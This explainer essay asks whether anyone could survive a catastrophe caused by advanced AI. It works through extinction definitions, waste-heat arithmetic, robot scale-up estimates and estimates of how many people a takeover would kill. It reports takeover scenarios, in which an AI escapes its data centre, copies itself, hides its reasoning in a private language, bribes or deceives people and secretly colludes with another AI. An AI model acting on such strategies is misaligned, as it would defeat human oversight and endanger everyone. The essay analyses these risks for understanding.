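# Could anyone escape a catastrophe caused by advanced AI?

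## What does it mean to say that no one could escape?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says on its page *Extinction from AI* that the three most cited AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement. The group insists that "extinction" is meant literally.

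People can escape or outlast most disasters. They flee wars, sit out epidemics and rebuild after earthquakes. Some writers on AI risk hold that no one could escape a disaster caused by a superintelligent machine, because no bunker, island or planet would be beyond its reach. This is a much stronger claim than that AI could do terrible harm, since someone could accept that AI might kill half the people alive and still think the other half could get away.

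### Extinction, disempowerment and survivable disasters

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one. Humans should expect to lose any contest of planning or invention against such a machine, though it would still be bound by physical limits.

A misaligned AI has aims that go against what its developers intended. This is a worry because companies make today's systems through training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs satisfy the developers, and nobody can reliably read the system's aims from those numbers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates the problem with food. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich meals, which left humans with a taste for sweetness, and humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.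 Training might likewise produce an AI that behaves well in tests but pursues something quite different once it has more power over its surroundings.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs act for some group of people, or where they gain their power by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals.

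"Loss of control" is a broader term that governments tend to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters a good deal to anyone hoping to outlast the event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since they could leave people alive in a dystopia or on the margins of a world they no longer run.

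Extinction means the death of every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone lived. Not all researchers define it this way. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on the explainer site AISafety.info. Redwood Research's definition requires that everyone die within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If only four thousand people survived, on a remote coast, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition, even though the question of escape is about survivors like them.

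Disempowerment means that humans stay alive but permanently lose control of their future, even though they might be numerous, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from ordinary delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines but keep practical ways to challenge decisions and take back authority. Delegation becomes disempowerment only if people lose those ways permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation.

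An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so a person could live through one. A disaster with many survivors who can rebuild and govern themselves is not existential, however high the death toll. Worldwide disruption need not bring down civilisation, and the fall of civilisation need not kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to intervene, hide and adapt would all fail among people scattered across the planet in very different conditions.

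### The claim and its caveat

The best-known statement of the extreme view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they deny that this is hyperbole. But they call the situation "not hopeless" because no such machine exists yet and people can still choose not to build one.

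In this argument, training yields an AI with odd aims, the AI gathers resources to pursue them, and humans lose what they need to live, even if the AI bears them no malice. According to the AI Frontiers summary, the book compares humans to orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, though few people wish orangutans any harm. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if a conflict broke out, the more capable side would win. They consider the outcome an "easy call" and the route to it a "hard call", just as a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat any human without being able to predict its moves.

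According to Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not argue that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date, that current methods will be enough to produce it, or that it will kill people through a specific series of steps. The book includes an extinction story, but only as an illustration.

The title also doesn't express certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, perhaps leaving them paralyzed. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it overwhelmingly more likely that an AI would use up the Earth for its own ends and wipe out humanity in the process. Their claim is that this outcome is very probable, so one strange scenario in which someone lives would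 not refute it.

A pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, by A. Nobody, omits the caveat. It concerns billionaires, who can usually buy their way out of trouble and might survive an asteroid strike, a pandemic or a breakdown of public order in a well-stocked bunker. A. Nobody argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay treats as a machine far beyond human understanding, would leave no habitable "outside" to return to. Bunkers also depend on the outside world for spare parts and for the specialists who keep the air filters running. A. Nobody adds that the machine would have a reason to kill every survivor, because even one would pose some risk to it, however tiny, and a rational system would remove that risk.

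A. Nobody concludes with "absolute certainty" that no one would survive. The essay supports this only with reasoning and a closing conversation in which ChatGPT agrees, which adds very little. It is useful mainly because it applies the general thesis to the people best placed to prove it wrong.

### Four premises

The claim that no one could escape rests on four premises, though neither the book nor the essay sets them out as a list.

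The premise of reach is that the danger extends to every place where people are or could go. That would include capital cities, research stations in Antarctica, and any settlement people establish away from Earth.

The claim that no one could escape also assumes that no group would be left alive. This is separate from whether AI could reach everyone, since a power that can reach a village may still leave it alone. A. Nobody argues that the machine would hunt survivors because they might one day threaten it. Other writers think that side effects would be enough. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of the rapid growth of factories, power plants and computers that the AIs run for their own ends. It puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only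 about 25%, because AIs might have such a motive. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives one reason this growth might not spare the countryside. Living matter stores energy, and burning a square metre of it might yield about ten times the energy that the same area receives from a day's sunlight, though the paper notes that this figure is quoted from memory.

The third premise, surprise, is that no usable warning comes. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", write Yudkowsky and Soares in *Will there be warning shots?*. They reason that a machine able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistake that gives it away. Lesser disasters may well happen, but much weaker AI would cause them, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson. The premise still holds if warnings come but nobody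 acts on them in time.

Permanence means that the danger never fades. People who escaped at first, and their descendants, would have to avoid it forever.

### Why permanence changes the problem

A refuge is a place equipped and staffed so that a group can survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. It can work only if the catastrophe eventually subsides. A pandemic can subside when too few people are left to infect or when populations have become immune. After a nuclear war, soot in the upper atmosphere could block sunlight and ruin harvests, a condition known as nuclear winter, but the soot would eventually fall out of the air. Planners for either disaster face the hard but finite task of keeping enough people fed, healthy and away from the hazard until conditions improve.

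*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* says that a ruling superintelligence would behave more like a second civilisation than like an explosion or a disease. Its machine economy would stop growing only when it reached limits such as the matter and energy available in the solar system. Long before then, waste heat from its installations might make the Earth's surface too hot for people. Any survivors would face worsening conditions.

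A refuge with a 1% chance of failing in any given year, whether through disease, a broken water supply or discovery, has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a hundred and roughly a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. In general, with a constant yearly risk *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows for any *h* above zero. Survivors can avoid this if the yearly risk keeps falling. That can happen when they leave their shelter, spread out and rebuild, but a danger that never fades could prevent them from doing so.

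A catastrophe could also be permanent without a hostile machine. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay on how events in our lifetimes could shape the very long run, lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments with extremely persistent effects. People could live under such institutions indefinitely without anyone trying to kill them.

### Four kinds of scenario

In public discussion, "AI catastrophe" refers to events that have little in common. The table shows which premises each of four scenarios would meet if it unfolded as its proponents describe. It does not show how likely each scenario is.

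| Scenario | Reach | Thoroughness | Surprise | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI takeover: a misaligned superintelligence seizes effectively all power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control: people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back | Yes | Not necessarily; people may stay alive | Partly; the process is visible, but no single moment raises the alarm | Yes, if every way back closes |
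| Human attack assisted by AI: a state, group or individual uses AI to cause mass death | Possibly | No, unless it kills even isolated groups | Yes | No |
| Limited rogue-AI incident: an AI system acts outside human control and damages infrastructure | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the sudden takeover meets all four premises, and it is the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

People could lose control to AI gradually, through ordinary pressures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" form, in which competition and trust in the machines' judgement lead people to delegate important decisions. Each decision to delegate might be sensible at the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates passively ceding control from cases where AI systems actively undermine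 it. Living somewhere remote would offer little protection from a change in who runs the world's economy and governments, so people might be unable to escape it even if it killed nobody. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that keeping humanity alive would require so little of a superintelligence that even slight concern for human interests might be enough for it to do so.

People can launch an attack using an AI that works exactly as its makers intended. The attack could spread around the world and kill an enormous number of people, which is why its reach is rated "possibly". But the attackers would not take over the planet and keep remaking it, so anyone the attack missed could start to recover once the direct harm ended.

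*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, 2025) offers a useful scale for the limited incident. It grades loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and lasting as possible, such as extinction. An AI that crippled power grids across a continent would be in the bounded class. The scale doesn't cover the gradual scenario, because the paper leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain.

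Real events might fit more than one row of the table. A rogue-AI incident could turn out to be a failed takeover attempt, and an attack by humans could weaken the institutions that would otherwise have stopped a takeover.

### A claim that needs every premise

The full claim holds only if the AI can reach everyone, spares no one, takes people by surprise and remains a danger permanently. People in a place it can't reach may live. If it tolerates a few communities, they survive under its rule. A warning that people act on could give them time to stop the AI, or at least to prepare. And if the danger fades, a refuge with finite supplies might outlast it.

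Confidence in each premise also does not justify equal confidence in all of them together. Someone who gives reach an 80% chance, and each further premise an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. The premises probably support one another, since a machine that could find everyone would presumably also be good at keeping power. A believer might therefore put the probabilities of the later premises much closer to 100%, but needs a reason for each.

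All of this assumes that a superintelligence has taken over, and whether one would is disputed. A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, finds that its thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. AISafety.info accepts that an indifferent superintelligence in full control would end human life, but it also lists ways people could survive without hiding. They are not building the machine, aligning it with human values, keeping it under control, and stopping it partway through its attempt to take over.

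## How would a superintelligence affect places far from any city?

A research station in Antarctica and a fishing village on a Pacific island are hard to reach, but the people there depend on the same air and sunlight as everyone else. An AI could kill them through the side effects of its industry without finding them. This is a claim about what such an AI could physically do, not about whether it would choose to spare anyone.

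### The human fragility argument

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone alive agreed to try.

A prepotent AI need not be a superintelligence. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough: outdoing the world's best scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources too quickly for people to intervene, or manipulating nations into handing over what they own. They compare an AI that copies itself rapidly to a virus, which doesn't need to be cleverer than a large animal to kill it, only to get past its immune system.

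The human fragility argument begins with the fact that people can survive only in specific physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and their air and water can't contain too many poisons. Machines already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only inside equipment. A large enough change to any one of these conditions would be fatal to people, and a prepotent AI by definition makes large changes that nobody can halt.

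Critch and Krueger consider any particular route to an unlivable Earth improbable, but there are many. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those seven conditions had an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. In practice, one cause could upset several conditions at once, so the risks would not be independent and the overall chance would be lower.

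The argument has two weaknesses. Critch and Krueger compare an AI built without attention to safety to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be deadly. But AI developers live on this planet and have strong reasons to keep it habitable, so their AI would not be a random draw. Critch and Krueger accept that careful, coordinated work would reduce the danger, but add that nobody has a rigorous theory of how much. The argument also assumes an AI that people cannot stop. It explains why such an AI would endanger people everywhere, but how software in a data centre could become unstoppable still needs to be explained.

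### From a data centre to a global industry

An AI begins as software, so the first things it could take over are other computers and whatever those computers control, including money. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes an early model that could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. An AI with copies in many places would be much harder to switch off. Hacking by AI already concerns governments. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), published in *AI Frontiers*, mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

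An AI without robots would need human help for any physical task, and money can buy that help. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports their view that a new superintelligence would probably depend on people at first and might trick, bribe or frighten them. Deception may not be necessary. In *AI 2027*, workers move to new industrial zones for the salaries, and an AI manager gives them detailed building instructions through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The forecast assumes that an AI would be extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics, but not that it could talk anyone into anything.

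Robots matter so much because the number of humans limits how much work humans can do. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the growth of an automated economy into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. The second relies on "autonomous replicators", machines that can produce more machines like themselves without people. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, a still speculative technology that would assemble products atom by atom.

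An AI could do without people only once the second phase was well under way, and that would be hard to achieve. For computer chips alone, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine and transport the raw materials, build the chip factories and operate them. But investors would have good reason to pay for much of this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

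Once factories can make their own workforce, growth can compound, and industry begins to encroach on the places where people live. Mines, factories and solar panels take up land, solar collectors overhead could block sunlight, and pollution could spoil the air. *AI Frontiers* and other outlets usually discuss automated growth under human owners, but the machinery would need the same land and energy if an AI ran it for its own ends. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might instead take the planet apart for materials, or cool its surroundings close to absolute zero because computers can run more efficiently in the cold.

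A remote community might avoid some of these effects for years, since construction would not reach every island at once, but it could not escape a change in global temperature.

### How much heat would make the Earth unlivable?

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat barely affects the climate at present because it is tiny compared with the heat from the Sun. (Greenhouse gases, which trap the Sun's heat, are a separate problem.) The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget*. Climate Puzzles' *Earth’s Non-Solar Heat Sources* puts the total absorbed at 122,000 terawatts (trillion watts) and human energy use in 2022 at 20.4 terawatts.

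Waste heat would therefore have to grow about 6,100-fold, from about 20 terawatts to 122,000 terawatts, to equal the absorbed sunlight. That is about 12.6 doublings.

The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature. A simple body that radiated 240 watts per square metre, as the Earth does, would have a temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which is called the Earth's effective temperature. The surface is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat. If the planet had to shed twice as much heat, its effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, to roughly 303 kelvin, an increase of about 48 kelvin. If the surface warmed by the same amount, its average temperature would rise from about 15 °C to about 63 °C.

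| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Rise in effective temperature (kelvin) | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling every 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,560 | 1.3 | 7 years | 245 years |
| 10 | 20,480 | 10 | 10 years | 350 years |
| 12 | 81,920 | 35 | 12 years | 420 years |
| 12.6 | 122,000 | 48 | about 13 years | about 440 years |

Most of the warming comes at the end. After seven doublings, the planet has warmed by little more than one kelvin. If each doubling takes a year, the remaining 47 kelvin would come in less than six years.

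Energy use that doubles every 35 years grows by 2% a year, a little faster than the recent pace. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reports that the world's energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts the total at just over 600 exajoules, or an average of about 19 terawatts. At 1.7% a year, energy use would double every 41 years, and 12.6 doublings would take more than five centuries.

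Waste heat could become a problem even without AI. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used simple models of Earth-like planets and found that energy use growing at about 1% a year could end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. The calculation above gives about 880 years at the same rate. An AI-run economy might reach that point within a couple of decades.

The example assumes that the energy comes from sources other than sunlight already absorbed on Earth. These could include nuclear power and sunlight that machines collect in space and beam down. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses light that would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds little heat unless it covers something bright, such as ice.

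An economy that relied on solar panels on the ground would run out of land before it overheated the planet. If panels converted a fifth of those 240 watts into electricity, covering all the land on Earth would supply about 7,000 terawatts, which is only eight or nine doublings from today's energy use. This would be little better for farmers, since crops cannot grow under panels that cover all the land.

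Energy use may never grow 6,000-fold. An AI might move its industry into space, or limit the heat on Earth to protect its own equipment. The calculation shows only that a growing machine economy could make Earth's whole surface unlivable under ordinary physics, and that the time this would take depends almost entirely on how quickly the economy doubles.

### Two stories about the end

Two published stories put these steps together, though neither is evidence that events would unfold this way.

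*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, spends three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable. According to The Spectator, Sable runs on 200,000 chips in a data centre and thinks in a private language that its engineers can't read. It escapes, gathers human followers, pays criminals to work for it and sets up a laboratory in a remote barn, using money from a person it has steered towards gambling wins. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the Lawfare review of the book (Kraus, 2025), adds that Sable starts a pandemic and improves itself into a full superintelligence.

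Sable then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Solar cells darken the sky, crops fail, and small fusion generators reproduce every hour until the oceans boil. Anyone still alive dies, wherever they are. Starting from a single one-watt generator, their combined output would match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs after 57 doublings, or about two and a half days, if materials and space allowed. But nobody has built anything like these generators, and the story gives no reason to be confident that any person or AI could.

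*AI 2027* relies on more familiar machines. In its "race" ending, one of two, the American government and a leading AI company fear losing to China, so they keep using a system that some of their own researchers distrust. By the end of 2028, special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to merge into a single successor under the guise of a peace treaty. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it then spreads across the prairies and icecaps for about three months.

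At that point the AI decides that people are in the way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones then hunt down the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines". In this story, physical expansion gives the AI the motive and the machinery to kill people, but those in remote places die in a deliberate attack, well before waste heat could have reached them.

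Buterin (2025) challenges that last step in *My response to AI 2027*, arguing that the fatal attack is "far from the slam-dunk" the story describes because the defenders would have powerful AI too. The scenario's dates are also less certain than its title suggests. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

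### How long would the AI need people?

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on an internet forum, argues that an AI could conceivably kill everyone without robots, but would then stop running too, because it needs a steady supply of electricity and working data centres. Until robots can maintain both, people can shut it down. To survive without people, it would need machines that could do the work of a whole economy, and the post identifies chip factories as the hardest part.

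Robots are currently a long way from this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most customers bought them for research or marketing, because they could do little useful work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Spectator that "we can do pathetically little with them" and pointed to self-driving cars, which enthusiasts had expected everywhere by 2020.

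Binder thinks the gap could close quickly. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, and operators have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. The machines lacked a mind to control them, which AI is starting to provide. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This seems a fair reply to the claim that the hardware is hopeless, though folding laundry is still far from running a mine or a chip factory.

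Even a successful robot industry would take time to replace people. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's plant in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. If 10 million robots worked around the clock, they could work as many hours as about 42 million people on a 40-hour week. Billions of people do physical work today. An AI would need to replace everyone who keeps its power plants, mines, ports and factories going, though not hairdressers or nurses.

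A superintelligence might become more dependent on people in the early years. Binder expects that a robot boom could draw more human workers into factories while it lasted. He also argues that a few jobs that only people could do would not hold back growth for long. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But those remaining workers could halt the whole system by walking out, which would be a problem for an AI trying to do without people.

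### How quickly could factories multiply?

The waste-heat example used a doubling time of one year, a figure Binder reached by a different method. He took the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and removed the need for human labour. He then used John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which this economy could grow. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays.

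The speed comes from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An economy that could build its own workers could put far more of its output into new factories. Assuming no new technology and no superintelligence, Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, and that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

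These growth rates are for an economy that is already automated, and growth would be slower during the transition. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. If energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would match the absorbed sunlight after about 17 years. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years, so the total would be about 27 years. Both figures extend Binder's results far beyond what the tables can support, because nobody knows how an economy 6,000 times larger would obtain its materials. He finds that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, but expects new technology to make his assumptions outdated within a few doublings.

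The Epoch AI report gives more cautious estimates for the first few years. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. New factories take six to nine months to build in China under favourable conditions and at least two years in most Western countries. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

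In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028, about two years sooner than the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for humanoids. The comparison is rough, because the story doesn't specify what kinds of robots it means, and Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, which matter a great deal in a takeover scenario. Even a superintelligent manager, though, would have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive, at least until it had redesigned the whole process.

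Some researchers consider much faster growth possible. *AI 2027* points out that insects and plants can double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. Biology shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that mines, chip factories and power stations could be made to do the same. Yearly doubling is currently the fastest rate based on industrial data.

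### Could anyone stop it partway?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional AI Sable gets past every obstacle. Kraus sees those obstacles as chances to stop it. Researchers could investigate when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't follow, companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could tighten security. He also doubts that the world would be as oblivious as the story requires, since Sable's plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

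Kraus objects more broadly that "intelligence is not the same as power". A superintelligence might have excellent ideas for new weapons or self-copying factories and still need years of experiments to make them work. It might also face billions of other capable AI systems, some of which could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those systems on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus is right that a successful takeover is unproven. Neither the fragility argument nor the heat calculation helps show that a takeover would succeed, because both are about what would happen afterward.

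A large robot industry would be hard to hide. The forum post argues that people would see a conventional build-up and attack it before it was finished, so an AI would probably work in secret or from inside a country it already controls. *AI 2027* describes a more troubling possibility, in which people see the factories and are delighted with them. Diseases disappear, incomes soar, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. The AI still uses human workers well into 2028, and they could stop work, but by then hardly anyone wants to.

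Competition would make a halt even harder. Binder argues that if one country banned automated industry, others would gain by allowing it, and any agreement would have to hold everywhere. His argument concerns growth that people own and profit from, and governments might act very differently if they believed the machines were about to turn on them. They would need to believe this early, because an AI-run industry that began at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubled every year would still be smaller in the sixth year but would overtake it in about seven years.

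## Would it let some people live?

If a misaligned AI has already taken over and nobody can stop it, whether anyone survives depends mainly on its goals. Even a slight interest in people might be enough, because sparing them could take almost none of its resources.

In the Redwood Research notes on fatalities from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He estimates a 25% chance that it would cause extinction, and expects it to kill about half of the people alive at the time. He warns that these are "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. They are still useful because he gives a number for each step, so readers can see where they disagree.

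### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Killing people might help an AI take control. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and mass killing could remove those threats. A far stronger AI could ignore them. Other AIs might also kill many people in failed attempts to take control. Greenblatt thinks the struggle itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

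Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several readers of the Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and have to worry about foreign sanctions, whereas an AI might not need subjects or trading partners. This is a serious weakness in the comparison. Greenblatt's better argument is that killing provokes resistance, so a patient AI might do better to build up its power quietly. He points out that the slaughter at the end of *AI 2027* makes almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over.

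The industrial expansion described earlier could also kill people as a side effect. Greenblatt expects it to leave no survivors unless the AI has some motive to spare them.

Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Its training data would be full of humans, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. For example, it might rewire everyone's brain so that they approve of it. Greenblatt counts this as death if the victims would have considered it as bad as dying, or if it turned them into extremely different people. He thinks such motives are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

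### How much would it cost to spare people?

For an AI that planned to spread through space, the main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for any probe to reach them, so an AI that set out later would reach fewer galaxies. If the reachable region shrank over roughly ten billion years, an AI that waited a year would lose about one part in ten billion of what it could otherwise obtain, and one that waited a month would lose about one part in 120 billion.

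Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. In a reply to a reader, he suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters. It would then slow down where necessary while it moved people into them, and finish the expansion afterwards.

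Saving the Earth itself would require more from the AI. Greenblatt guesses that moving more of the growth into space would take less than three extra years, and probably less than one. The least demanding option might be to scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads, which would use perhaps a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. Each option would take only a tiny amount of the AI's time or resources, but an AI that wanted to use as little as possible would not leave people living in their homes.

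People also need little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, although growing food and running shelters would take much more.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on avoiding the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that even one weak preference of this kind about humans would matter more to a superintelligence than the small gain from using their resources.

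However, an AI that could spare the Earth at little loss to itself would still need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

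Yudkowsky's argument refutes the common claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone simply because space is so large. It doesn't refute Greenblatt or Christiano, who assume the AI has some motive to spare people and argue that a very weak one could be enough.

### Why might it want to?

Training might give an AI some concern for people. Greenblatt thinks this could be a general reluctance to override the wishes of existing intelligent beings, rather than a special fondness for humans. He compares it to what humans might do if we found aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, and doubts that we would do anything as bad as killing them.

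The AI might also keep people alive in exchange for something from someone else, such as an alien civilisation that it expected to meet and that valued living humans. In a more speculative version, called acausal trade, the two sides never communicate, but each predicts what the other wants and does its part because it expects the other to do the same.

Ordinary trade with humans would offer much less protection. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the principle assumes that both sides continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. A superintelligence might likewise get more from the land and sunlight that people use than from anything they could sell it.

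A slight motive might also fail to save anyone. Greenblatt describes three ways this could happen:

- The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing one another for resources, so that any AI that paused for people would lose a large share to its rivals.
- The AI might simply never get around to it. Human organisations are notoriously bad at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, and very capable AIs might be too.

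Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days to spare people could decide a war between two equally powerful AIs, but it would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone would compensate it for doing so. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

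He then makes two small adjustments. He cuts the 20% to about 15% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, which would probably overcome the obstacles. He also allows for the possibility that the AI might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

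An active wish to kill adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds 5, provided industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Adding 15, 4 and 5 gives 24%. If people have to survive each danger in turn, the chance is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%, which is reasonable given how rough the inputs are.

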